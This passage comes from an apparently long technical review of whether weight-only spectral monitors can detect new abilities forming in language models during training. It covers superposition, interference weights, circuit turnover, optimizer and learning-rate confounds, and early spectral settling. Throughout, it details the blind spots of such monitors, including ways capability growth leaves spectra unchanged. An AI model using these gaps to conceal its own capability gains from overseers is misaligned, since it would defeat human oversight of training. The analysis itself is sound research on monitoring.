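Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and a feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that are always present learned only the two most important and represented each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it learned four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it learned all five, arranged as a pentagon.

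The spectrum of such an arrangement is easy to calculate. If n features of length 1 are spread evenly around a circle, with n at least 3, then

```
W Wᵀ  =  [ n/2   0  ]        singular values  =  √(n/2)  and  √(n/2)
         [  0   n/2 ]
```

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Features | Singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 |
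| Pentagon | 5 | 1.58 and 1.58 | 2 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 1.73 and 1.73 | 2 |

Going from five features to six raises both singular values by about 10%. No outlier appears, the ratio between the two values stays at 1, and the stable rank stays at 2. Multiplying every weight in the pentagon by 1.095 would produce the same spectrum without adding a feature.

If the network replaces one of the five features with a new one, the spectrum is the same before and after. A monitor might still catch the exchange in progress. Suppose the old feature's weights shrink steadily to zero while the new feature's weights grow at the same rate. One singular value falls from 1.58 to 1.41 halfway through, then returns to 1.58 by the end. A checkpoint saved halfway through would show this dip, which looks more like losing an ability than gaining one.

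The hexagon is an idealisation. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features don't form a hexagon in their models, although three pairs of features that occur together do. The lengths in trained models also differ slightly from 1.

Equal singular values also occur in arrangements other than polygons. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, and found that nearly all used their full capacity. They proved that at full capacity the features split into groups that don't interfere with each other, and that the singular values within each group are equal. If a group has p features of length 1 in d dimensions, each singular value is √(p/d), so adding a feature raises all of them by a fraction of about 1/(2p). For a single group of 1,024 features in 512 dimensions, the increase is about 0.05%.

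A new feature changes the spectrum much more when the layer has unused dimensions. If 512 dimensions hold 100 features in perpendicular directions, 100 singular values are 1 and the other 412 are 0. Adding another perpendicular feature raises one value from 0 to 1. In a real matrix, noise would fill the unused dimensions, and the new feature's singular value would be the kind of outlier that random-matrix theory describes.

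Which of these cases applies to a new ability probably depends on how rare it is. In the toy models, important features were the last to lose their own dimensions as sparsity rose, and features that never occurred together shared dimensions most readily. If language models behave in the same way, a specialised skill that matters in only a small share of the training text would tend to share dimensions, and the spectrum would be least sensitive to skills of this kind. However, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

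Some weight statistics remain useful under superposition. In the toy models, the sum of the squared singular values roughly equals the number of features learned, so it rises from about 5 to about 6 when the model learns a sixth. But this works because the task pushes every learned feature towards length 1. In a language model, weight decay and the learning rate also affect the sum, and it would be hard to attribute a rise of one part in a thousand to a new feature.

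Ivanov and colleagues are more optimistic about spectral methods than this suggests. They recommend looking at the directions as well as the values, and measuring how much of each feature lies in each group of directions, which distinguishes models whose overall spectra look alike. But a developer needs a list of the features to do this. In a toy model, the features are the columns of W. In a language model, researchers usually have to find them by training another network on activations, which requires running the model on text.

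### Large weights that do nothing

Superposition also creates connections between features that the task doesn't need. In the toy model, the matrix WᵀW shows how strongly each input feature influences each output feature. For the pentagon, every feature influences itself with weight 1, its two neighbours with weight 0.31 and the other two with weight −0.81. The task needs only the five weights of 1. The other 20 are side effects of representing five features in two dimensions, but they make up 60% of the sum of the squared weights. The bias and the ReLU remove much of their effect on the output.

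*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls these interference weights. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a relatively complicated task, they overlapped in size with the useful weights, so a size threshold would not cleanly remove them. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a simpler toy model from different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two runs might therefore separate useful weights from interference without test data, but it would mean training a frontier model twice and matching up the features of the two models.

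A trained language model has interference weights too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then wrote out the direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and predictions. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each calculated from the model's matrices. The largest one from the token "IN" to a predicted token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

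Other large weights were useful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters. But overall, the size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it helped. Turner and colleagues got much better results by measuring each weight's effect on the model's predictions, and could then remove the least effective 70% while increasing loss by only about 0.01. However, they estimated those effects on about 537 million tokens of training text. The weights alone don't show that the connection from "IN" to "utions" is useless, because that depends on what the text contains.

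When a singular value rises, a weight-only monitor cannot show whether the cause is a useful new connection or interference from features that happen to share that value's directions.

### Small changes in many heads

The signal may also be too weak to detect because it is spread across many matrices. A pattern three times as strong as the random-matrix threshold produces a clear outlier if a single matrix contains all of it. If 16 matrices each contain a sixteenth of the pattern and their outputs add up, the combined effect is the same, but no outlier appears because the strength in each matrix is only 0.19 times the threshold.

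Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues suggest that some abilities do involve this many heads. They patched attention patterns into an earlier Pythia checkpoint one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the correct token. Patching in more of the highest-ranked heads together raised that probability further on all four tasks: copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

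Even for one task, the same heads don't always matter most. In seven runs of Pythia-410m, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different examples of the copying task. On average, two examples shared about 6 of their top 16 heads. This is far more than chance would produce, but the overlap ranged from 2 heads in one run to 10 in another.

These experiments changed attention patterns, not weights. A head's attention pattern depends on both its QK matrix and the vectors that reach it from earlier layers. If an earlier layer starts to supply new information, a later head can begin to attend to the right token even though its own weights have hardly changed. The spectra of some of the 16 heads may therefore not have changed detectably. The experiments don't show how many, and the researchers chose the cutoff of 16.

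Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found smaller induction circuits, with only three to six heads, in models with 124 million to about a billion active parameters. Removing these heads harmed induction much more than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The two results are compatible because Xu selected heads with a strong induction pattern, whereas Baherwani and colleagues counted any head whose attention raised the probability of the answer.

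A small circuit is still hard to monitor if nobody knows where it will form. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on short stories that sometimes required it to recall a code word. All six runs learned the task, each with different heads. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. A monitor calibrated on those four heads would have tracked the wrong heads in the other five runs.

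### The ability stays while the heads change

The heads responsible for an ability can also change after it has formed. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu compared the first heads to pass an induction test with the heads that passed at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMo only gained heads, but Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest. Two heads in OLMoE at first gave the right token about 160 times the attention it would get under a uniform spread, but this ratio fell to 3 for one and 1 for the other by the end of training. Another head's ratio rose from 25 to 165.

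Xu then removed the heads that had stopped passing the test, to see whether they still contributed. In Pythia, removing them early in training lowered accuracy on an induction task by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end made no difference, because by then they attended mainly to the first token of the text. One of the OLMoE heads was still useful because it had switched to finding the earlier copy of the current token, which is a step in induction. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from a baseline of only 4 to 5%. Each model comes from a single training run, so what happened to any one head may be due to chance.

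This turnover would be a problem even for a monitor that could detect every change in the weights. A head that takes on induction late in training looks like a new mechanism, but the model has had the ability for most of the run, so an alarm at that point would be false. A monitor that averages a statistic over all heads could also miss the change, because the average might hardly move while one head takes over from another.

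### The same ability with a different signature

A monitor that looks for a particular signature also relies on the mechanism forming in the usual way. Li tested this assumption by training small models under restrictions. Each model had two attention layers with four heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence used a new random rule for which token usually followed which, so the models could not memorise the answers and had to learn induction.

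Li restricted the QK matrices by adding a penalty to the training loss. One penalty made each matrix symmetric. The other, used only in models with RoPE, removed the directional part, which treats one token back differently from one token ahead. Li trained five seeds in each condition:

| Position encoding | Restriction | Time to learn induction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | None | 600 steps |
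| Learned vectors | Symmetric QK matrix | 1,740 steps (2.9 times as long) |
| RoPE | None | 940 steps |
| RoPE | Symmetric QK matrix | About 1.7 times as long |
| RoPE | No directional part | About 1.4 times as long |

Every restricted model learned induction as well as the unrestricted ones. With RoPE and a symmetric QK matrix, the previous-token head spread its attention over distance just as it did in an unrestricted model. Its QK matrix had an asymmetry of about 0.005, compared with 0.71 for random weights. A monitor designed to detect that matrix becoming asymmetric would have missed the head, even though it worked normally.

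Nobody would impose these penalties on a real run, and the delays suggest that an unrestricted network will usually find its default solution first. The results matter more when a developer changes the architecture. Li had predicted that symmetry would barely hinder models with learned position vectors, but it hindered them more than any other restriction. It is therefore risky to assume that a signature found in one kind of model will also appear in another.

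### Measuring connections between heads

The obvious reply to these problems is that a monitor doesn't have to discard the directions. The checkpoint contains them, and composition scores such as K-composition use them to measure how strongly one head reads what another writes. For an earlier head with OV matrix B and a later head with QK matrix A,

```
score   =  ‖AB‖ / ( ‖A‖ ‖B‖ )

‖AB‖²   =  sum over i and j of   α_i² β_j² (v_i · u_j)²
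```

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The α_i are the singular values of A and the v_i its input directions, while the β_j are the singular values of B and the u_j its output directions. If each matrix has only one nonzero singular value, the score is 1 when B writes exactly where A reads and 0 when the two directions are perpendicular. The spectra are the same in both cases. For random directions in a model of width d, the score is about 1/√d, or 0.036 at GPT-2's width of 768.

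A whole-head score can nevertheless miss a connection. Suppose that each head has 64 equal singular values and that exactly one output direction of the earlier head matches one input direction of the later one. The rest are random. Splitting the heads into components, one for each singular value, makes the match much clearer:

| What is compared | Score with the match | Score for random directions |
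|---|---|---|
| Whole head with whole head | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Matching component with whole head | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| Matching component with matching component | 1 | 0.036 |

*Talking Heads* (2024) reports this kind of improvement in GPT-2 Small. The test case was indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads that do this. When whole heads were scored, pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Scores computed from individual components revealed almost the full circuit without running the model.

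Whole-head scores worked better in Li's search for previous-token heads, but that search was easier because the induction heads were already known. The connection between a previous-token head and an induction head may also use more of the two heads' capacity than most connections do.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses the singular vectors of QK matrices to trace signals between GPT-2's heads on the same indirect-object task. The great majority of earlier heads affect a later head's attention score to some extent, so direct tracing is uninformative. Keeping only the few singular directions that carry the signal removes much of the noise, and the remaining paths generally affect performance on the task. But the method selects these directions by running the model on examples of the task, so it can't replace a monitor that uses only the weights.

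The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of heads. With L layers of H heads, there are H² × L(L − 1)/2 pairs in which one head comes before the other:

| | GPT-2 Small | Model shaped like Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 16,128 |
| Pairs of heads | 9,504 | 129 million |
| Pairs of components | 39 million | 2.1 trillion |

These figures count only one type of connection between heads. An earlier head can also influence a later head's queries or the information it copies, and including these two types triples the figures.

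Computing the scores is feasible. With the heads kept in their compact form, each pair takes about 5 × 10^8 operations in the larger model, and all pairs take 7 × 10^16, about the same as computing all the spectra of a checkpoint. The same multiplication also gives the scores for the components. Deciding which scores matter is harder. If one pair in 10,000 gave a false alarm, each checkpoint would produce about 12,900 false alarms. A monitor could reduce this number by flagging only the pairs whose scores have changed most since the last checkpoint, but it could then miss a mechanism that grows slowly.

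Superposition also limits this approach. When two singular values are equal, as in the pentagon, any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid singular vectors. Splitting the matrix into components then gives arbitrary directions that don't correspond to features, and a tiny change in the weights can replace them with completely different ones. Whole-head scores don't depend on that choice, but they failed to pick out the indirect-object circuit. Interference affects both kinds of score, because two heads can be strongly connected in the weights without ever being active on the same text.

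The scores also leave out the MLPs, which hold most of the weights in a model like Llama 3 405B. Multiplying two matrices gives the exact connection between two heads only along the direct path through the residual stream. If the signal passes through an MLP on the way, its effect depends on which neurons the input activates.

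## How much of the signal comes from the optimizer?

A new mechanism can form without changing the spectrum of the weights, and the spectrum can also change for other reasons. The optimizer applies every change to the weights, and developers often adjust its settings during a run. Interpreting an alarm therefore requires knowing how much those settings change the spectrum by themselves.

### Learning rate and weight decay

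The learning rate η sets the size of each update. Together with weight decay λ, it determines how large the random part of a matrix becomes. Suppose that one weight receives a random update of typical size η at each step, while weight decay multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. Its variance s² stops growing when each step removes as much as it adds:

```
η²  =  2ηλ · s²        so        s  =  √( η / 2λ )
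```

Doubling the weight decay makes the random weights 1.41 times smaller, and cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves them. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) reports the same relationship for models trained with AdamW. Once training has settled, all the singular values scale with √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, while the shape of the spectrum hardly changes. The largest singular value is therefore a poor signal on its own. Ratios of singular values and stable rank should be much less affected.

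A falling learning rate could still change the shape within a single run. By the random-matrix formula, noise of level σ = 1.2 produces a bulk that ends at 2.4, which hides a pattern of strength 1. If the learning rate drops to a quarter and stays there, the noise gradually shrinks to σ = 0.6 and the bulk then ends at 1.2. If the pattern stays at strength 1, because losing it would raise the loss, an outlier appears at 1.36 although the model has learned nothing new.

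The Pythia models show how much late training can depend on these settings. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a curve to the sizes of the individual weights in each matrix, rather than to its singular values. In Pythia-70m, the typical weight in the attention output matrices was largest at step 10,000 and had shrunk by 46% by the end of training. In Pythia-6.9B, it was still growing at the end. Both models trained on the same data for 143,000 steps, but the smaller one had a peak learning rate about eight times as high. Weight decay acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for the small model and 830,000 for the large one. The models also differ in size and initialisation, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

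Ding advises comparing such trajectories with the warmup and decay of the learning rate. Finding the source of a transition also requires records of the data, the schedule, and the gradients or optimizer state.

### Heavy tails from large steps and small batches

Large learning rates can change the shape of a spectrum early in training. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network to imitate a simple function, using all 2,000 examples at every step to avoid noise from sampling batches. One step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 left the first layer's spectrum almost unchanged, while one step at a rate of 2,000 produced an outlier. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, a rate of 1 was enough to produce one. As training continued, the outlier and the bulk merged into a heavy tail. With the same data and function,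 this took 10 steps at a rate of 1 and up to 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.1.

The experiments show that the learning rate can determine whether and when a heavy tail appears. They don't show that a heavy tail can appear without learning, because the network was learning in these experiments. Under gradient descent, one step began to reduce the loss at the same learning rate that produced an outlier.

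Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, extended this work to 330 runs and fitted a formula for the time until a heavy tail appears:

```
time  ∝  gap^(-0.63) × d^(0.77)
```

Here the gap is the distance between the outlier and the bulk after the first step, and d is the number of inputs. Doubling the gap shortens the time by 35%, and doubling d lengthens it by 71%. The formula explains 68% of the variation among the runs that developed a heavy tail. Adam and AdamW behaved alike, but plain gradient descent never produced a heavy tail at the rates Liu tested, even when it produced an outlier. A method that uses only the signs of the gradient didn't produce a heavy tail either. Heavier tails didn't consistently go with better predictions on new data.

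*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) compared three ways of training on the same task. Gradient descent left the starting spectrum unchanged, stochastic gradient descent (which uses small batches) added one outlier, and Adam produced a heavy tail. The learning rates and batch sizes also differed. The heavy-tailed network generalised best, so its spectrum partly reflected better learning, not only a different update rule.

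Batch size matters because a gradient averaged over fewer examples contains more noise. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes a small image classifier trained with batches of different sizes. With 1,000 images per batch, the spectrum of its first fully connected layer still looked random after training. Smaller batches produced outliers, then a heavy tail, and at five images per batch the matrix had lost much of its rank. But the learning rate was 2 divided by the batch size, so it rose from 0.002 to 0.4 as the batches shrank, and the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of learning rate. Language model developers often raise the batch size during a run. Meta doubled it twice while training Llama 3 405B, which would have halved the random part of each gradient.

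### Muon and the shape of each update

AdamW treats every entry of a matrix separately. It divides an average of the entry's recent gradients by their typical size, so on the first step the update to each entry with a nonzero gradient is plus or minus the learning rate. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on the whole matrix. It averages recent gradients, keeps the singular directions of the result and makes all its singular values nearly equal.

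Suppose the gradient is the matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Leaving out the learning rate, the updates are:

```
gradient          AdamW, first step      Muon
[ 3  0 ]          [ 1  0 ]               [ 0.89  -0.45 ]
[ 4  5 ]          [ 1  1 ]               [ 0.45   0.89 ]
```

| Update rule | Singular values of the update | Ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 6.71 and 2.24 | 3 | 1.11 |
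| AdamW, first step | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.62 | 1.15 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the weights start at zero and the gradient stays the same, the weights end up with the same ratio between directions as the updates. A monitor would then detect one dominant direction under gradient descent and none under Muon. Real gradients change from step to step. Random movements partly cancel while persistent ones accumulate, so Muon can still produce outliers. But it moves the weights as far in weak and noisy directions as in strong ones, which should make outliers less prominent.

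Experiments on trained models mostly agree with this. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that Muon restrained the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in a 0.5-billion-parameter Llama model in a way that AdamW did not. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) reports that, at the same weight decay, models trained with Muon ended with a higher effective rank than those trained with most other optimizers. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), the flat spectrum comes mainly from limiting the largest singular values of each update.

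Even a small change to the optimizer's update rule can affect the signal. *Muonᵖ* (2026) raises the singular values of the update to a power p, whereas ordinary Muon makes them equal. With this change, the average effective rank fell much more sharply, especially early in training. Someone monitoring the rank could easily mistake this drop for a new pattern taking over.

The optimizer's effect also depends on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare lost stable rank under AdamW but kept it under Muon. A small vision model did not lose stable rank under AdamW. A correction measured on one kind of data might therefore be wrong for another.

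The power-law exponent α also depends on the optimizer. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) tracked α in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Under AdamW, α in the first layer fell below its supposed limit of 2 almost at once. Under Muon, it at first fluctuated between 3 and 6. After 20 passes through the data, the two networks had similar accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the two curves were fitted with different options and nobody tuned the learning rates.

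Some structure seems to be independent of the optimizer. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) measured the step size that would reduce the loss most along each of many directions in a transformer with 64 million parameters. The overall profile of these step sizes was similar during a Muon run and an AdamW run. However, measuring it requires training data, so a weight-only monitor could not use it.

### One dominant direction or two

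The optimizer may also affect Xu's signal, which comes from recent weight updates. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* compares the two optimizers on the 51-million-parameter TinyStories model:

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dominant update directions | 2 | 1 |
| Ratio at the spectral edge | About 10 to 30 | About 3 to 5 |
| Validation loss | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |

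Both models also scored above 80% on a test of recall in unfamiliar settings. If the comparison is right, two models can acquire similar abilities with quite different signals, and a threshold calibrated on AdamW would not work for Muon.

Xu calls the result preliminary, and the fivefold difference in learning rate could also explain it. The count of two for AdamW also depends on the definition. If the number of dominant directions is the position of the largest ratio, the AdamW model had only one in 56 of 72 windows, the same number as Muon. The paper elsewhere gets two by choosing the ratio that correlates best with validation loss. The largest ratio was also much smaller in those 72 windows, averaging 2.17 and never exceeding 5.90, compared with 10 to 30 in the optimizer comparison. The windows used checkpoints 200 steps apart, whereas the comparison followed every step, which may explain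 some of the difference.

### When the training data changed

In Xu's GPT-2 experiment, the signal changed soon after the training data did. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until step 17,600 and on OpenWebText, another such collection, from step 17,800. Xu tracked σ₃/σ₄, the ratio of the third singular value of recent updates to the fourth, and used three methods to find when it changed. The ratio's steepest change and a statistical test both pointed to step 18,000, and a running total of its deviations pointed to step 18,200. These estimates fall 200 to 400 steps, or one to two checkpoints, after the switch to OpenWebText.

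Validation loss changed even sooner. It fell from 3.291 at step 17,600 to 3.162 at step 17,800, a drop about three times as large as its total improvement over the previous 3,800 steps. Some of that drop may come from measuring the loss on different text, but anyone watching the loss would have noticed the drop at the first checkpoint.

The data were not all that changed. At the same point, the learning rate went from a cosine schedule, which lowers it gradually, to a constant 0.00003, and training moved from an Nvidia H100 to an Apple M4 Max. A change in the learning rate could produce this kind of signal by itself. Suppose that the ten updates in a window are perpendicular to one another and equally large, and that the learning rate then doubles:

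| Updates in the window at the new rate | Singular values | Which ratio equals 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ten of 1 | None |
| 1 | One of 2, nine of 1 | σ₁/σ₂ |
| 3 | Three of 2, seven of 1 | σ₃/σ₄ |
| 10 | Ten of 2 | None |

The ratio σ₃/σ₄ jumps from 1 to 2 and falls back, although the updates contain no pattern. Real updates are not perpendicular, so this shows only that the schedule is a possible cause.

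The signal was also spread across the whole model. Xu divided the weights into eight groups, including the token embeddings and the small set of weights that normalise each layer's input. In every group, the correlation between σ₃/σ₄ and validation loss was between 0.82 and 0.92. A new schedule or new data would be expected to produce this pattern because they affect every matrix, whereas a new mechanism would presumably be concentrated in fewer places.

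There is some evidence that the ratio contains information that the loss doesn't. Validation loss explained 88% of the ratio's variation, and the remainder still helped to predict later loss (p = 0.018). But this test didn't remove the influence of the learning rate. The experiment shows that the signal is sensitive to changes in training, but it gives no evidence that the signal can detect a new capability, because Xu wasn't looking for any particular ability.

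### Subtracting the expected effect

If a developer could predict how the training settings move a spectrum, they could subtract the prediction and examine what is left. Some of this is easy to do. Dividing each update by its learning rate would remove the false signal in the table above. The developer can also subtract the weight-decay part of each AdamW update, which Xu calculated for the grokking runs. Dividing a matrix's singular values by the width of their bulk removes any change that scales the whole spectrum equally. These corrections don't require another training run, but they don't remove changes in the spectrum's shape.

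A twin run could capture those too. The developer would train a second model with the same architecture, optimizer, schedule and batch sizes, but on data from which the ability cannot be learned. Any difference between the two spectra beyond the usual variation between seeds would be evidence of the ability. In small models, Howe's runs that could not acquire induction and Xu's unlearnable arithmetic tasks used much the same design, but to count false alarms, not to correct the signal. For a frontier model, a full twin would double the compute needed for training, and measuring the variation between seeds would take several twins. A smaller twin needs less compute, but outliers can appear at different times in models of different widths. The most serious problem is that the developer has to know what the ability is to remove it from the data, so the monitor loses the main advantage of using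 only weights.

A short branch avoids some of these problems. Before changing the learning rate or the data, the developer could copy the model and continue training the copy under the old settings. In the GPT-2 experiment, four branches from step 17,600, all on the same hardware, would cover each combination of old or new data with the old or new schedule. Comparing them would show which change caused the signal. In a run of a million steps, a branch of 1,000 steps adds 0.1% to the training compute. Branching would work for planned changes, but it can't provide a baseline for a whole run.

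The alternative to a twin is a mathematical model of the schedule's effect. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives equations for how singular values drift, fluctuate and repel one another under stochastic gradient descent. Its forecasts agreed with the spectra of a transformer and an MLP. But developers generally train large language models with AdamW or similar methods rather than stochastic gradient descent.

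*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) models how the typical size of the weights in Pythia-70M follows a moving target proportional to √(η/λ) under AdamW. The weights overshoot the target while the learning rate is falling, and weight decay then brings them back down. This model is close to the baseline a monitor would need, but it predicts the sizes of individual weights, not singular values.

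Such a model would have to be very accurate, because a pattern just above the random-matrix threshold barely moves the top singular value past the edge of the bulk. When Ding compared the final weights of five Pythia models with the √(η/λ) rule, the errors ranged from 7% to 36%. OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same published peak learning rate and weight decay, yet the typical weight in one is about five times as large as in the other. A monitor can remove much of this error by measuring the bulk directly instead of predicting it, but the correction for changes in the bulk's shape would have to be just as precise.

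It is also unclear whether the optimizer's effect can be separated from learning. In Pythia-70M, the learning signal supplied 88–94% of the force that made the weights grow early in training, so a baseline fitted to that growth already includes ordinary learning. Subtracting the baseline would leave only departures from the usual course of training, and could remove the signs of an ability that formed at the usual pace.

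## What changes at the size of a frontier run?

In language models of up to 2 billion parameters, the shape of the weight spectra changes mostly near the start of training. Abilities that form later therefore do so while that shape barely changes, and in a large model many abilities form at the same time.

### A spectrum that settles early

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all. This removes the overall size of the matrix and leaves only the shape of its spectrum. They then measure how far the shape moves in one training step:

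```
p_i        =  σ_i / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...)
variation  =  √( sum of (p_i after the step - p_i before it)² )
```

The example matrix with singular values 6.71 and 2.24 has the shape 0.75 and 0.25. If the smaller value grew to equal the larger, the shape would change to 0.5 and 0.5, a variation of 0.35.

In GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the variation peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The variation then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss fell much more slowly from there. The weights were still far from their final values, as step 1,000 is only 5% of the way through the 20,400-step run. The variation also settled early in a larger GPT-2 and in two Llama-style models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. The level can differ between runs. In a shorter GPT-2 Small run with the same kind of optimizer, the variation settled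 at about 0.001.

For this run, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction starts to form at about step 780, while the spectra are still changing quickly. The abilities that developers worry about probably form much later, so induction may be an unusually easy test for a weight-only signal.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the shape must settle in a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head that trains on all its data at every step. When an update changes a matrix, the singular values together move no further than the matrix does. The update is no larger than the learning rate times the size of the gradient, so

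```
variation  ≤  constant × (learning rate) / (size of the matrix)
```

The proof assumes that the weights start small and keep growing, that the gradients stay bounded, and that no direction in a matrix becomes negligible compared with the strongest. Under these assumptions, the shape of the spectrum settles because each update is a smaller and smaller share of the matrix. The bound holds whatever the updates contain, so a settled spectrum doesn't mean the model has stopped learning.

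A second theorem limits how fast the loss can fall once the shape has settled, but it assumes that the model gives the correct answer the highest score at every position, which no language model does on ordinary text. The experiments also don't support a simple link between variation and learning. Adding weight decay to the 0.5-billion-parameter model increased the variation and lowered the final loss, whereas cutting the learning rate lowered both the variation and the loss.

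### What small changes can still contain

A new pattern changes the shape of the whole spectrum so little that even a variation of 0.0001 per step can hide it. In a random 768 by 768 matrix, the size of a query matrix in GPT-2 Small, the singular values add up to about 652 if the bulk ends at 2. If a pattern of strength 2 forms, the largest singular value rises from 2 to 2.5, which moves the shape by 0.5/652, or about 0.0008. The settled spectrum moves that far in eight ordinary steps, so nobody would notice the change if the pattern took a few hundred steps to form. In a matrix 16,384 wide, the same pattern would move the shape by only 0.00004.

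The largest singular value, however, has risen by 25%. Someone who tracked that value separately could see the pattern form, and it would be easier to see because the rest of the spectrum is steady. Early settling is therefore a serious problem for a monitor that summarises the whole spectrum in one number, but less so for one that follows individual outliers.

If the variation stayed at 0.0001 per step for the remaining 19,400 steps, most of the movement must have cancelled out. If every step had moved the shape the same way, the total would be 1.9, about 45 times the length of the random matrix's whole list of normalised values. Small changes could still add up to a slow drift that carries information, but detecting it would require comparing checkpoints that are far apart, which would delay the alarm.

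As further evidence that the spectrum settles, Zhang and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the final spectrum is soon nearly 1. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it is a weak test here because singular values are never negative. Even a random matrix's spectrum has a similarity of 0.85 with a completely flat one. In the 768-wide example, the new outlier lowers the similarity only to 0.9998.

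### Spectra in public checkpoints

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), an early study by the AI safety company Conjecture, found that the query, key and value weights in some layers developed large outliers, which continued to develop late in training. The study examined Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters at every thousandth step. The spectra of the MLP matrices had a power-law shape by the first of these checkpoints and changed little afterwards, while the attention output matrices stayed close to random throughout. The layers with these outliers differed between model sizes, so a small model would be a poor guide to where to look in a large one.

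The directions settled much later than the values. Conjecture listed the tokens most closely associated with each matrix's leading directions and compared the lists with those from the final checkpoint. The number of matches rose mainly towards the end of training. Directions were more stable in larger models, which would help a monitor that tracks them. The added stability could mean that larger models form lasting representations sooner, or only that their weights stay closer to their starting values.

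Some changes in the weights would be hard to interpret. In the same study, the distance of the query, key and value weights from their starting values began to change abruptly at around step 20,000 in all the models, though not in the same way. Conjecture suspected the learning-rate schedule but could not explain the change.

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and much longer training than earlier work. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo 2 architecture on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and examined published OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had begun to form a heavy tail. From 100 billion tokens onwards, they also had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither random-matrix theory nor a power law describes well.

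This qualifies the finding that spectra settle early. Zhang and colleagues' longest runs ended at about 105 billion tokens, roughly where the more complicated spectra begin, so the settled phase they found may not last through a frontier run. However, Borodin and colleagues used separate runs of 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, rather than checkpoints from one run. Their comparison therefore can't show when an outlier appeared or whether any ability followed it.

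### Better at mathematics with the same spectrum

Borodin and colleagues also trained their models further on specialised text, a common last stage of pretraining. After 10 to 20 billion tokens of mathematics, the models were much better at school-level word problems, but their singular values had hardly changed. To check whether these small changes mattered, the researchers put the old singular values back into the new matrices and kept the new directions. The models performed as well as they had before the values were replaced.

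This is the most direct evidence that a language model can improve greatly at a task without a useful change in its spectra. It applies most clearly to late training, because the learning rate in this stage started at the main run's lowest value and fell to zero. The models may also have already had much of the underlying ability and only learned to use it better.

The weights still contained information about the new training, but simple statistics did not reveal it. Borodin and colleagues returned attention heads to their earlier state, one after another, and tested whether a statistic could identify the heads that mattered least for mathematics. Ranking the heads by the power-law exponent α, or by several other simple measures, worked about as well as ordering them at random.

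A comparison between two training runs worked better. For each head, the researchers measured how much further its weights moved during training on mathematics than during training on ordinary text from the same checkpoint. When they ranked the heads by this difference, they could undo the changes in up to 60% of them without a significant loss of quality. But like a twin run, this method requires knowing in advance that the subject is mathematics.

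### Many skills at once

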